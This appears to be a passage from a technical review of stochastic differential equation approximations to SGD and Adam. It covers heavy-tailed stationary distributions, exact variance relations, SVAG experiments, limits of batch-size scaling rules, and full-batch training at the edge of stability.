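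Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved that in linear regression, when SGD uses each example once, the parameters can converge to a distribution with infinite variance even if all moments of the data are finite, as they are for Gaussian data. The probability that a parameter exceeds a large value x falls as x^(−α), where α is the tail index. With one parameter, α is the positive number for which the average of |1 − ηa|^α equals 1, where η is the learning rate and a is the curvature of the loss on a random minibatch. All moments of order α and above are infinite. For Gaussian features of equal variance, the tails get heavier as the learning rate or curvature rises, or as the batch gets smaller.

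In the example, α is about 1.08. The SDE with matching noise also has a power-law tail, but its index is 2.33, so its variance is finite. For regression with one parameter, Ziyin and colleagues estimate the index as 2b/(ηλ) − b, compared with 2b/(ηλ) + 1 in continuous time. At ηλ = 1 and b = 4, the indices are 4 and 9, respectively. Their simulations agreed with the discrete estimate.

Power-law tails are hard to confirm from data. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) reports ten million steps of SGD on a simple regression problem whose stationary distribution is known to have a power-law tail. A statistical test still couldn't rule out a lognormal tail, which eventually falls faster than any power. Heavy-tailed parameters also don't imply heavy-tailed gradient noise, as *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) points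 out. In the one-parameter model, heavy-tailed parameters arise from repeated multiplication, and only if |1 − ηa| sometimes exceeds 1. If a finite dataset gives every minibatch a curvature strictly between 0 and 2/η, the parameter stays bounded and has no power-law tail.

### The squared gradient that the SDE leaves out

A calculation by Yaida identifies the source of the error in the variance. Suppose SGD has reached a stationary distribution, and let g be the minibatch gradient. The average of |w|² must be the same before and after a step. Expanding |w − ηg|² and writing ⟨ ⟩ for the stationary average gives

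⟨w·∇L⟩ = (η/2)⟨|g|²⟩

This relation holds exactly at every learning rate and for any loss and noise distribution, as long as SGD draws its minibatches independently and the averages exist. On the one-parameter quadratic, the average of |g|² is the noise variance σ² plus the average squared full gradient, λ²v. The relation becomes λv = (η/2)(σ² + λ²v), and solving for v gives the exact variance. Leaving out λ²v gives the SDE's variance instead.

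Yaida uses the relation to check whether training has levelled off and to decide when to lower the learning rate. The relation doesn't determine which stationary state SGD will reach. With full batches, for instance, it holds when the parameters rest at any local minimum. Some models, such as the separable classifiers in the section on SDEs, have no stationary state.

Ignashin and colleagues find the same omission in the equation for the whole distribution. Let p be the probability density of a single parameter and D(w) the noise variance. One step of SGD changes p by

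η(L′p)′ + ½η²((D + L′²)p)″ + terms of order η³

where primes are derivatives with respect to w. The SDE's rate of change, multiplied by η, contains only D in the second term. It leaves out ½η²(L′²p)″, which is of the same order in η as the noise term it keeps.

They restore the missing term by increasing the noise variance in the SDE from D to D + L′². In the model with fluctuating curvature, this gives exactly the right stationary variance and the right stability condition. Li, Tai and E had instead corrected the one-step error by changing the drift. The next table compares the equations on a quadratic with constant noise. "Average" is the mean of w after one step from w = 1, and "variance" is the stationary variance divided by that of the standard SDE.

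| | Average, ηλ = 0.5 | Variance, ηλ = 0.5 | Average, ηλ = 1.5 | Variance, ηλ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.5 | 1.33 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Standard SDE | 0.607 | 1 | 0.223 | 1 |
| Changed drift (Li, Tai and E) | 0.535 | 0.8 | 0.072 | 0.57 |
| Changed noise (Ignashin and colleagues) | 0.607 | 1.33 | 0.223 | 4 |

Changing the drift improves the average at ηλ = 0.5 but lowers the variance when it should raise it, because a stronger pull confines the parameter more tightly. This is consistent with the second-order theorem, which allows errors of order η², because the correction to the variance is itself of that order. Changing the noise corrects the variance but doesn't change the average.

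The changed noise gives the repaired SDE the right second moment but the wrong distribution, because the extra term represents a deterministic movement as noise. If the gradient noise is Gaussian and constant, the stationary distribution of SGD on a quadratic is Gaussian too. At ηλ = 1, the repaired SDE instead has a power-law tail with index 3, so its variance is right but its fourth moment is infinite. Without gradient noise, the repaired SDE still moves at random. At ηλ = 3, gradient descent doubles its distance from the minimum at every step. The variance of the repaired SDE also grows, but almost all of its paths converge to the minimum.

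### Measurements on trained networks

Ignashin and colleagues tested the variance formula on a small language model with 6.6 million parameters. They trained it on the Wikipedia corpus WikiText-2 until its validation loss levelled off, then took 100 full-batch steps. From that point they started 50 independent runs of SGD at each of three learning rates, with batches of 32. They measured how far the runs spread along 20 of the sharpest directions, where the curvature was between 46.5 and 55.8. At η = 0.001, the discrete formula and the SDE differed by less than 3%. At η = 0.010, where ηλ is about 0.5, the SDE underestimated the spread by about 23%, close to the error of about 25% that the quadratic formula implies.

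The discrete formula agreed with the measurements to within statistical uncertainty at all three learning rates. Its overall scale came from the runs at η = 0.001, so the comparison tests only how the spread changes with the learning rate. The largest value of ηλ tested was 0.56, well below the threshold. The starting point wasn't a true minimum, because the Hessian there had some negative eigenvalues, but this matters less in the sharp directions.

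The team could calculate the whole Hessian for two much smaller networks, with 386 and about 960 parameters. The spread levelled off in sharp directions but kept growing in nearly flat ones until the runs ended. A stationary distribution may therefore describe only part of a network's parameters. Shuffling the data instead of drawing each minibatch independently strongly reduced the spread in the 386-parameter network, so the exact formulas don't apply directly to ordinary training by epochs.

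### SGD can converge to a local maximum

Minibatch noise makes SGD spread out more around a minimum than the small-rate theory predicts, and it can also keep SGD at a local maximum. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the loss ½xw², where x is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average curvature is −½, so w = 0 is a local maximum, and gradient descent moves away from it at every learning rate.

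At η = 0.8, a step of SGD multiplies w by 0.2 or by 2.6. The average factor is 1.4, so the average of w grows exponentially. But a long run contains about as many steps of each kind, and two steps, one of each kind, multiply w by 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.52. Almost every run therefore converges to the maximum, while increasingly rare runs with many factors of 2.6 drive the average up. SGD converges to the maximum in this way for η between 0.5 and about 1.28. It escapes at smaller η. It also escapes at larger η, but only because the steps are unstable, and similar instability would also drive it out of a minimum.

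In simulations at η = 0.8, the runs gathered at the maximum as predicted. Adding ¼w⁴ to the loss creates two minima, at about ±0.71. Many runs started close to them, but none converged to either.

An SDE whose noise variance is proportional to w² has the same trap, so the failure isn't simply due to continuous time. With the noise matched to this example, the SDE holds the parameter at the maximum for every η above about 0.44, without the upper limit of 1.28 that comes from the discrete steps. The trap depends on the noise vanishing at w = 0, so a theory with constant noise doesn't predict it. Adding a little constant noise prevents exact convergence, although the parameter can still spend a long time near the maximum.

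Ziyin and colleagues found similar behaviour in a network with one hidden neuron that predicts w₂(w₁x)². They trained it on a single input whose label was randomly −1 or 2. At η = 0.001, SGD reached the global minima, where the loss is 2.25. At η = 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at the origin, a stationary point with a loss of 2.5 that is not a minimum. Training diverged at η ≈ 0.11. They also constructed a two-parameter loss on which SGD converges to the sharper of two kinds of minima, because the noise acts only along the axis on which the flatter ones lie.

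The examples show that SGD at a fixed learning rate doesn't always escape maxima or prefer flat minima, but they don't show that either failure is common in practice. Large networks often have negative Hessian eigenvalues at the end of training. This is consistent with SGD being trapped, but it could also mean that SGD hadn't yet escaped.

### Obstacles to a general proof

A general theorem for moderate learning rates would have to overcome several separate difficulties, and adding higher-order terms to the SDE helps with only some of them.

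The most familiar difficulty is the expansion in ηλ. The correction series for the path breaks down at ηλ = 1, as the section on modified losses showed, but the series for the stationary variance converges up to the stability threshold at ηλ = 2. Its factor 2/(2 − ηλ) equals 1 + ηλ/2 + (ηλ/2)² + …, which converges slowly near the threshold. At ηλ = 1.9, it takes 45 terms to come within 10% of the true value. With constant Gaussian noise and ηλ below 1, an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with a suitable pull and noise strength matches SGD exactly at every step. Above 1, no such process can, because successive positions of SGD tend to lie on opposite sides of the minimum, while those of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process are positively correlated. Higher-order terms can therefore correct some averages at moderate rates without describing the path.

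The approximation can also fail over long training times, even when ηλ is small, because the constant in the error bound can grow with the training time T. Higher-order terms delay this failure but don't prevent it. In the earlier example of a hill with loss −½w² and η = 0.01, gradient flow is wrong by over 1,000 at T = 10. The first correction reduces that error to about 7, but by T = 20 the corrected flow is wrong by about 290,000. It helps if something shrinks the errors, such as a pull towards a minimum, or if the method follows only the slow movement, as Katzenberger's theorem does.

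When the curvature of a quadratic fluctuates between minibatches, restoring the squared gradient gives the correct variance, but each higher moment has its own stability condition. With Gaussian curvature and ηλ = 1, the variance of SGD is finite when η²Γ is below 1, but the fourth moment is finite only when η²Γ is below about 0.58. Matching the mean and variance of a step can't reproduce all of these conditions. One can add the higher moments of the minibatch curvature one by one, but a proof about the whole distribution needs either all of them or a method that works directly with the random factors 1 − ηa.

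Heavy tails make the usual definition of weak approximation unsuitable over long times, because it compares averages of functions that may grow like any power of the parameters. If the tail index is 3, the average of w⁴ is infinite in the stationary state, and adding higher-order terms cannot give a meaningful error bound for it. Restricting the comparison to bounded functions would lose little that matters in machine learning, since test accuracy is bounded, but the existing proofs would need new estimates.

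Finally, a large step can leave the region where a quadratic describes the loss. Take L = √(1 + w²), whose curvature at the minimum is 1. At η = 3, gradient descent would diverge under the quadratic model, but on the actual loss it settles into jumping between about 1.118 and −1.118, because the slope never exceeds 1. Adding higher derivatives at the minimum to the approximation doesn't help, since the Taylor series of this loss converges only for |w| below 1. They can help when steps are shorter, as Rosca and colleagues found with a third-derivative term. In networks of rectified linear units, the slope changes abruptly where a unit switches on, so a Taylor expansion can't continue past that point.

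A second relation by Yaida can be used to detect this problem during training. Let M be the average of ggᵀ over minibatches. On a quadratic loss, a stationary state satisfies ⟨|∇L|²⟩ = (η/2)⟨tr(HM)⟩ at every stable learning rate, so a gap between the two sides shows that higher derivatives matter. Yaida also suggests plotting the average squared gradient against η and looking for a departure from a straight line. This test is harder to interpret at moderate rates, because even an exact quadratic departs from the line. With curvature λ and constant noise variance σ², the average is ηλσ²/(2 − ηλ), which is 33% above the line at ηλ = 0.5.

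## Tests of the approximation on neural networks (2021–2026)

No theorem establishes whether the SDE accurately describes a deep network's training at an ordinary learning rate, and the exact formulas in the previous section cover only models close to a quadratic. Researchers have therefore tested the SDE's accuracy by experiment.

Li, Malladi and Arora give a reason to think that ordinary training lies outside the range of the theorems. The first-order bound also holds for gradient flow, so when η is small enough for the theorem to guarantee a close match, SGD and full-batch gradient descent should perform equally well. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, the two differed by 14 percentage points in test accuracy.

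### Simulating the SDE with SVAG

A direct simulation of the SDE needs the full gradient and the noise covariance at every one of many tiny steps, which takes too much computation for a deep network. Li and colleagues avoid this with stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG), which needs only minibatch gradients. It divides the learning rate by a whole number l. At each step it draws two independent minibatches, with losses L₁ and L₂, and follows the gradient of

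½(1 + √(2l − 1)) L₁ + ½(1 − √(2l − 1)) L₂

The two weights sum to 1, so the average gradient doesn't change. Their squares sum to l, so the noise covariance grows from Σ to lΣ. With l = 1, the weights are 1 and 0, and SVAG is ordinary SGD. With l = 5, they are 2 and −1.

SVAG takes l steps in the time of one SGD step. Together, these steps have an average movement of about −η∇L and a noise covariance of about l × (η/l)² × lΣ = η²Σ, the same as for SGD. But the effects that the SDE leaves out shrink as l grows. The squared full gradient, the source of the SDE's variance error described in the previous section, now contributes l × (η/l)² = η²/l. The skewness of the noise also fades as 1/l, but it would persist if one lowered the learning rate and the batch size together.

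Li and colleagues prove that, for a fixed η and a fixed training time, the averages of smooth test functions under SVAG and the SDE differ by at most C/l. The conditions on the loss resemble those of the earlier theorem, but η doesn't have to be small. One can therefore train a network with increasing l and check whether the results stay close to those of SGD or settle somewhere else. The SDE is a good description of the measured quantity only in the first case.

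For the quadratic with constant noise, a modest l is enough to expose an error in the approximation. The stationary variance of SVAG is 2/(2 − ηλ/l) times that of the SDE. At ηλ = 1.5, this ratio is 4 for SGD (l = 1), 1.23 for l = 4 and 1.05 for l = 16.

### Agreement at one batch size and failure at another

The main test used a 32-layer residual network with batch normalisation, which relies on averages over the minibatch. Li and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, with l between 1 and 32. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, SVAG's validation accuracy closely followed that of SGD throughout training. With batches of 1,024 and a rate of 6.4, the SVAG curves also converged as l grew, but to a different curve from SGD's.

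The ratio η/b is 0.00625 in both settings, so the SDE is essentially the same in both. The linear scaling rule predicts that SGD will also behave similarly in both, but its accuracy got worse at the larger batch size, while the simulated SDE's accuracy remained good.

The agreement at batches of 128 also held for VGG16, an older image classifier, with and without normalisation layers, and for learning rates that rose and fell during training. But on CIFAR-100, two networks with group normalisation, which doesn't use minibatch averages, departed from the SDE even at batches of 128, and a larger l improved their accuracy. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the approximation held at batches of 128 and failed at 1,024.

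The theorem assumes independent minibatches, but SVAG gave similar accuracy when Li and colleagues shuffled the data instead. This seems to conflict with the penalty that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived for shuffled data. Li and colleagues suggest several explanations. The penalty's derivation requires a small learning rate and covers one epoch, while these runs lasted hundreds of epochs. The derivation also requires the minibatch losses in an epoch to average to the full loss, which random crops and batch normalisation prevent.

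These experiments compare accuracy curves, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't verify the weak approximation in their theorem. Two algorithms can classify equally well while their parameters fluctuate differently, so an error in the spread, like the one Ignashin and colleagues measured in a language model, may not show up in accuracy.

### Does the shape of the noise matter?

SGD can behave differently from the SDE because its steps are finite or because its noise isn't Gaussian. SVAG removes both differences at once. To test the effect of non-Gaussian noise alone, Li and colleagues used noisy gradient descent, which keeps steps of length η but replaces the minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. They used group normalisation and no data augmentation so that the covariances could match exactly.

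| Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Gradient descent | SGD | Noisy gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 125, η = 0.8, rate drops at step 24,000 | 75.5 | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| 32-layer residual network, batches of 125, η = 0.8, rate drops at step 32,000 | 76.5 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| VGG16, same settings | 80.9 | 86.8 | 86.5 |
| 32-layer residual network, batches of 500, η = 3.2 | – | 82.3 | 82.5 |

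Gaussian noise did as well as minibatch noise in every comparison. The table is weaker evidence about gradient descent, because it was run with settings that suit SGD. Full-batch training can do much better with a different recipe (see the section on modified losses). The accuracy of gradient descent also dropped suddenly late in training here, which the team attributes to the interaction of normalisation with weight decay. Since SGD and noisy gradient descent take steps of the same length, their agreement does not justify replacing those steps with continuous movement.

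The result bears on a dispute about whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed. In 2019, Şimşekli and colleagues reported that the gradient noise of an image classifier was closer to an α-stable distribution than to a Gaussian. An α-stable distribution has infinite variance when α is below 2. They proposed replacing Brownian motion in the SDE with a Lévy process, which can jump. Xie and colleagues objected in 2021 that Şimşekli's group had measured the noise as if it were identically distributed across all parameters.

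Li and colleagues also proved that the estimator can mistake Gaussian noise for heavy-tailed noise when the noise is correlated between parameters. The estimator compares the size of single entries of the noise vector with the size of sums of many entries. For 100 independent Gaussian entries, the sum is typically ten times as large as one entry, and the estimate is correctly α = 2. If the entries are Gaussian but perfectly correlated, the sum is 100 times as large, and the estimate is α = 1, which would wrongly indicate heavy tails.

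This undermines the original evidence without showing that the noise is always close to Gaussian. A separate study in 2020 found finite variance for an image classifier, but for the language model BERT the measured variance had not stabilised after ten million samples. Malladi and colleagues regard the question as open because the moments of such distributions are hard to estimate from samples. They also note that nobody had proved an approximation bound for the proposed Lévy equations. (At fixed parameters, a finite dataset always gives noise of finite variance, so the practical question is whether a Gaussian is accurate at ordinary batch sizes.) *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* uses a heavy-tailed distribution for the noise of single examples and a Gaussian for averages over larger batches.

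### When the full gradient is too large

The failure at batches of 1,024 has an explanation that doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights before such a layer by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. Li and colleagues consider a network in which this holds for all the weights w. Moving along w then doesn't change the loss, so every minibatch gradient g is orthogonal to w. With weight decay of strength ρ, a step of SGD gives

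|wₖ₊₁|² = (1 − ηρ)²|wₖ|² + η²|g|²

Weight decay shrinks the weights and the gradient steps lengthen them, until the two effects balance. Let R, G and N be the long-run averages of |w|², |∇L|² and tr(Σ). The average of |g|² is G + N, so for SGD

(2 − ηρ)ρR = η(G + N)

The same calculation for the SDE gives

2ρR = ηN

The product ηρ is tiny (0.0004 for η = 0.8 and a weight decay of 0.0005), so the important difference is that the SDE omits G, the same squared gradient it omits on a quadratic. Li and colleagues call N/G the noise-to-signal ratio. They prove that if R, G and N for SGD are all within a factor C of their values for the SDE, then N/G must be at least 1/(C² − 1). For C = √2, the noise must be at least as large as the signal.

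On a one-parameter quadratic with constant noise, G/N equals ηλ/(2 − ηλ), so the signal G and the noise N are equal exactly when ηλ = 1. With many parameters, G and N are sums over all directions. N can then be much larger than G even if ηλ is close to 2 in a few sharp directions, so a high N/G doesn't guarantee that the SDE is accurate in every direction.

### Predicting where the linear scaling rule fails

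The same balance limits the linear scaling rule. Suppose one multiplies η and b by κ. If the rule worked perfectly, R and G would stay the same and N would fall to N/κ. The right-hand side of SGD's equation would then change from η(G + N) to η(κG + N), while the left-hand side would barely change. Both can hold approximately only if κG is small compared with N. Allowing R, G and bN to change by a factor of up to C, Li and colleagues prove that the rule must fail if

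κ > C²(1 + N/G)

Measuring N/G in a single small-batch run can give an estimate of the largest batch size worth trying. For example, if N/G is 20 at b = 32 and C² = 2, the limit is κ = 42, or a batch size of about 1,340.

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on residual networks and VGG-19 with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They counted the rule as failing when the test error was more than 1.2 times the lowest error at any batch size. The rule began to fail close to the predicted batch sizes, including at 1,024 in the SVAG experiment. The theorem only gives a point beyond which R, G or bN must change substantially, so it doesn't guarantee such accurate predictions of test error. Setting C² = 2 worked across the experiments, but Li and colleagues have no theory for why it should.

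They also examined whether a second-order equation would avoid the failure. In a network with this scale invariance, wᵀH∇L = −|∇L|², so the extra term (η/4)|∇L|² in the second-order SDE of Li, Tai and E pushes the weights outwards and restores the missing ηG in the balance. The first-order equation must therefore disagree with the second-order one under nearly the same condition that makes it disagree with SGD.

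A higher-order equation could therefore avoid this particular error in principle, although the proof covers only one relation between R, G and N. It might do little to explain test accuracy, because SGD's accuracy falls where the approximation fails, while the first-order SDE's does not. This evidence suggests that the missing term describes what goes wrong at large batches rather than a benefit of large steps.

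### Noise-dominated and curvature-dominated training

Smith, Elsen and De had described the limit of the rule differently in 2020. In what they call noise-dominated training, batches are small and gradient noise determines the best learning rate, which grows in proportion to the batch size. In curvature-dominated training, batches are large and the learning rate reaches the stability threshold of the full loss before the noise becomes important. The SDE applies only to noise-dominated training because it requires η to be far below that threshold.

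In one experiment, a wide residual network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with the learning rate tuned at each batch size. Without momentum, the best learning rate grew linearly with batch size up to about 512 and then stopped growing. Test accuracy was constant up to the same batch size and fell beyond it. Small-rate theory also predicts that momentum only multiplies the effective learning rate by a constant. Consistent with this, SGD performed equally well with and without momentum at batch sizes below 512, but momentum helped at larger ones.

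The equal-step comparison from the first section used the same network, trained for 9,765 steps at every batch size, again with momentum and the best learning rate for each size.

| Batch size | Test accuracy (%) | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.5 | 0.232 |
| 1,024 | 94.5 | 0.107 |
| 2,048 | 94.9 | 0.058 |
| 8,192 | 94.6 | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 92.5 | 0.019 |
| 32,768 | 89.9 | 0.039 |

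According to the SDE account, the largest batches give worse test performance because matching the temperature η/b of smaller batches would require a learning rate above the stability threshold.

They conjectured from the same account that the best temperature for test accuracy doesn't depend on the length of training. With batches of 64, they extended training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. The learning rate that minimised the training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the rate that maximised test accuracy fell by a factor of only two. This supports the idea of a preferred noise level, though they limit their conclusions to the architectures and learning rate schedule they used.

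### Equations for Adam

Most large language models are trained with Adam or a close relative. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and changes each parameter by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant. Malladi and colleagues derived SDEs for Adam and for RMSprop, a related method without the average m, and proved that both SDEs are first-order weak approximations.

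A linear loss shows why the resulting scaling rule differs from that of SGD. Let the full gradient be a constant c and the noise have standard deviation s, much larger than c. Then √v is close to s, and each RMSprop step is about −ηg/s. After k steps, the parameter's movement has mean −kηc/s and variance kη². To keep the mean and variance the same when s changes, η must be proportional to 1/s and k to 1/η². Since s is proportional to 1/√b, where b is the batch size, the learning rate should grow as √b and the number of steps should shrink as 1/b, which keeps the number of epochs fixed.

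The full rule also adjusts β₁ and β₂, which control the memory of the running averages. If the batch grows by a factor κ, the rule multiplies 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ and divides ε by √κ. For κ = 4, the learning rate doubles, and the common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 become 0.6 and 0.996. Starting from β₁ = 0.9, the rule can't go beyond κ = 10, where β₁ reaches zero.

Malladi and colleagues tested the rule on networks including ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a 12-layer GPT. Test accuracy changed by at most 1.5% between small and large batches in the large vision tests, and perplexity, a measure of a language model's prediction error, changed by at most 0.5. They also adapted SVAG to Adam, replacing each ordinary step with l² smaller ones. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with l up to 8, the runs stayed close in accuracy, gradient norm and tr(Σ), which is a stricter test than comparing accuracy curves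 alone.

The approximation requires the noise to dominate the gradient. Malladi and colleagues show that no SDE can approximate RMSprop on the linear loss when the noise is much smaller than the gradient. If β₁ and β₂ stay fixed as η tends to zero, the noise averages out, and Adam approaches a deterministic method that uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

The limiting equation also depends on how the hyperparameters scale with η. Malladi and colleagues let 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ shrink as η², with each step lasting a time η². *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) lets them shrink as η, with each step lasting a time η, and obtains a different SDE for Adam. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) systematically works out the possible scalings for RMSprop. One scaling keeps the squared full gradient in the equation for v, and another agrees with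 the square-root rule. A real run uses fixed values of η, β₁, β₂ and b, which don't determine which limit to take, so only experiments can show which equation describes the run best.

*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) argues against deriving scaling rules from an SDE alone, because one rule for RMSprop preserves the equation but changes its initial condition, and therefore its solution. It proposes choosing a quantity that matters, such as the loss at which training levels off, and deriving the rule that preserves it. For SGD, this again gives the linear scaling rule.

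### The case for an inexact equation

Recent work has not extended the theorems to ordinary learning rates. *Degenerate Stochastic Delay Modified Equation* (2026) proposes a continuous model for a reduced-noise variant of SGD. It finds close agreement between the two on a two-parameter quadratic problem at η = 0.01, which tests the derivation in the regime where it should hold.

Other researchers defend the SDE as a way to predict how results change with a setting, without claiming that it follows SGD closely. The strongest recent example is *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, which studies differentially private training, where the influence of any single example on the model is limited. Private SGD caps each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise, and a smaller privacy budget ε (unrelated to the ε in Adam) requires more noise. The paper uses SDEs to predict how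 the loss at which training levels off depends on ε when the other settings stay fixed. The part of that loss due to privacy should grow as 1/ε² for private SGD and as 1/ε for a private method that uses only gradient signs. The best learning rate should be proportional to ε for private SGD and independent of ε for the sign method.

Logistic regressions on film reviews and on programming questions showed the predicted growth. The pattern also held for test loss and for a private version of Adam, which the theory doesn't cover. Adam needed a separate check because a theory of the sign method doesn't automatically apply to it. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, trained over 1,300 language models and found that sign-based methods with momentum consistently did worse than Adam, even after careful tuning.

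*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) uses an SDE to explain a result from over 250 training runs of language models. The runs started from a model trained on general web text and continued training with a fixed amount of mathematical text added. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage, mixing in the mathematical text early gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end, but when the rate stayed constant, saving it for the end was better. An SDE on a quadratic loss reproduces this reversal, although according to the paper such a model doesn't capture the full complexity of training. Because the experiments had already found the effect, this explanation supports the theory less strongly than a successful prediction would.

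Both examples concern the balance between progress and accumulated noise, which the SDE preserves. In private training, the added noise is also Gaussian by design and often large. The SDE's success in these examples gives little reason to trust it on questions about stability, because it has no stability threshold at 2/η.

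## Full-batch training at the limit of stability (2021–2026)

Stability is a concern even without minibatches. Full-batch training has no gradient noise, so the SDE approximation reduces to gradient flow, and gradient descent differs from gradient flow only because its steps have finite length. A low initial learning rate doesn't keep this difference small, because the curvature of the loss changes during training.

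### Sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there

Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent at a constant learning rate, and tracked the sharpness. At η = 2/600, under squared loss, the sharpness rose for almost the whole run without reaching the threshold of 600. At η = 0.01, it rose to the threshold of 200, and gradient descent began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing swings, as it would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later, the swings were large enough to make the loss spike, but the run didn't diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fell over the long run, with many short rises.

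The team called the rise progressive sharpening. Both the rise and the edge of stability that followed it appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks, under squared and cross-entropy loss, in a transformer trained on text, and in standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. The next few eigenvalues of the Hessian also rose and levelled off near 2/η. With momentum μ, the sharpness levelled off at the higher threshold of 2(1 + μ)/η.

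Another experiment shows that the learning rate limits the sharpness. The team trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness had levelled off at 200, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and levelled off at the new threshold, 300.

### No practical rate is small enough

The small-rate proofs in earlier sections require ηλ to be well below 1, but at the edge of stability it is about 2 in the sharpest direction. Lowering the rate raises the stability threshold, 2/η, and the sharpness then tends to climb to the new threshold. Training avoids the edge only if η is below 2 divided by the highest sharpness along gradient flow. For the CIFAR-10 network whose sharpness peaked at 2,227.6, such a low rate would make training very slow. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the training time gradient flow took to reach 99% accuracy, 14.91. The last row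 is from an actual run.

| Requirement | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| ηλ at most 0.1 throughout | 0.000045 | about 332,000 |
| ηλ below 2 throughout | below 0.0009 | at least 16,622 |
| None (edge of stability) | 0.16 | 329 |

The small-learning-rate theory breaks down for this network even without minibatch noise. The limit theorems are still true, but they describe learning rates too small to be practical. The correction series behind the modified loss doesn't cover practical rates either, because it diverges at ηλ = 1. Even the standard guarantee that a gradient step lowers the loss requires the sharpness to be below 2/η.

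### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

A quadratic model predicts the growing swings but not the recovery. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the recovery by expanding the loss to third order. Let S(w) be the sharpness, and take a reference point where it equals 2/η. Let u be the sharpest direction there, and x the displacement of the parameters along u. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

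∇L + (2/η)xu + ½x²∇S

with ∇L and ∇S taken at the reference point. The middle term is the one a quadratic has, and it produces the oscillation. The last term arises because a displacement x adds about ½Sx² to the loss, and this addition is smaller where S is smaller. Its sign doesn't depend on the sign of x, so successive swings don't cancel it. The same force acts in the valley ½h(y)x² from the section on label noise, but here the instability, not noise, keeps x away from zero.

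Now let y be the sharpness minus 2/η, and define α = −∇L·∇S and β = |∇S|². To keep the algebra short, assume that ∇L and ∇S are orthogonal to u and point in directions with negligible curvature. Along u, a step multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y) = −(1 + ηy). It also moves the parameters by −η(∇L + ½x²∇S), which changes the sharpness by η(α − βx²/2). The two updates are therefore

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

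The number α measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and progressive sharpening means that it is positive.

For example, let η = 0.01, α = 5 and β = 100,000, and start with x = 0.001 and a sharpness of exactly 200. At first, x is too small to have much effect on the sharpness, which rises by 0.05 per step. As y becomes positive, x flips sign at every step and grows in size, by 1% per step when y = 1. After about 100 steps, |x| passes √(2α/β) = 0.01, where the effect of the oscillation balances progressive sharpening. The sharpness has reached about 204 by then and starts to fall. |x| keeps growing until the sharpness drops below 200, and peaks at about 0.026. The oscillation adds x²/η to the loss, or about 0.065 at its peak, which explains the spikes. The oscillation then shrinks, the sharpness falls to about 196, and descent raises it again.

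When η is small, the simplified updates repeat this cycle almost unchanged. In the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the cycle usually faded after a few rounds, with |x| settling near √(2α/β) and y near zero.

### The constrained path and its theorem

Over a cycle, βx²/2 averages α, so the oscillation cancels the part of the descent that would raise the sharpness. Movement in the remaining directions continues. Gradient descent therefore stays close to the path of projected gradient descent on the problem

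minimise L(w) subject to S(w) ≤ 2/η

Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. (The formal version also requires the gradient along u to be zero.)

Damian and colleagues proved that their equations, with coefficients that change during training, predict the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path up to smaller terms. The theorem requires η√α to be small, which means that the sharpness must rise slowly, but ηλ need not be small. In the example, η√α is 0.022 and ηλ is 2.

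The theorem covers on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, the same order as the length of one cycle, so it doesn't cover a whole training run. It assumes that α stays positive along the constrained path, that only one eigenvalue is near 2/η, and that the third derivatives of the loss are bounded and don't change too fast. The last condition failed in some experiments, especially with logistic loss, and those cases required a more general set of equations. In tests on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer, gradient descent stayed near the constrained path throughout training, while its distance from gradient flow grew steadily.

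### Central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, gave up following each swing and derived an equation for the time-averaged parameters. Averaging the expanded gradient over many steps removes the term in x, because x averages zero, but leaves the term in x². If σ² is the average of x² and each step takes one unit of time, the averaged path obeys

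dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Under this equation the sharpness changes at the rate η(α − βσ²/2). Experiments show that the sharpness stays near 2/η, and setting its rate of change to zero to match gives σ² = 2α/β. In the numerical example, σ² is 0.0001, so a typical swing is 0.01.

Several eigenvalues often reach 2/η together, and the individual swings then become hard to predict. The average still has a simple equation. Let C be the covariance matrix of the oscillation:

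dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½∇tr(HC))

The second gradient is taken with C held fixed. C is a covariance, so it can't have negative eigenvalues. It must also be zero outside the directions whose curvature is exactly 2/η, and it must stop those curvatures from rising further. Together these conditions determine C. When all curvatures are below 2/η, C is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow.

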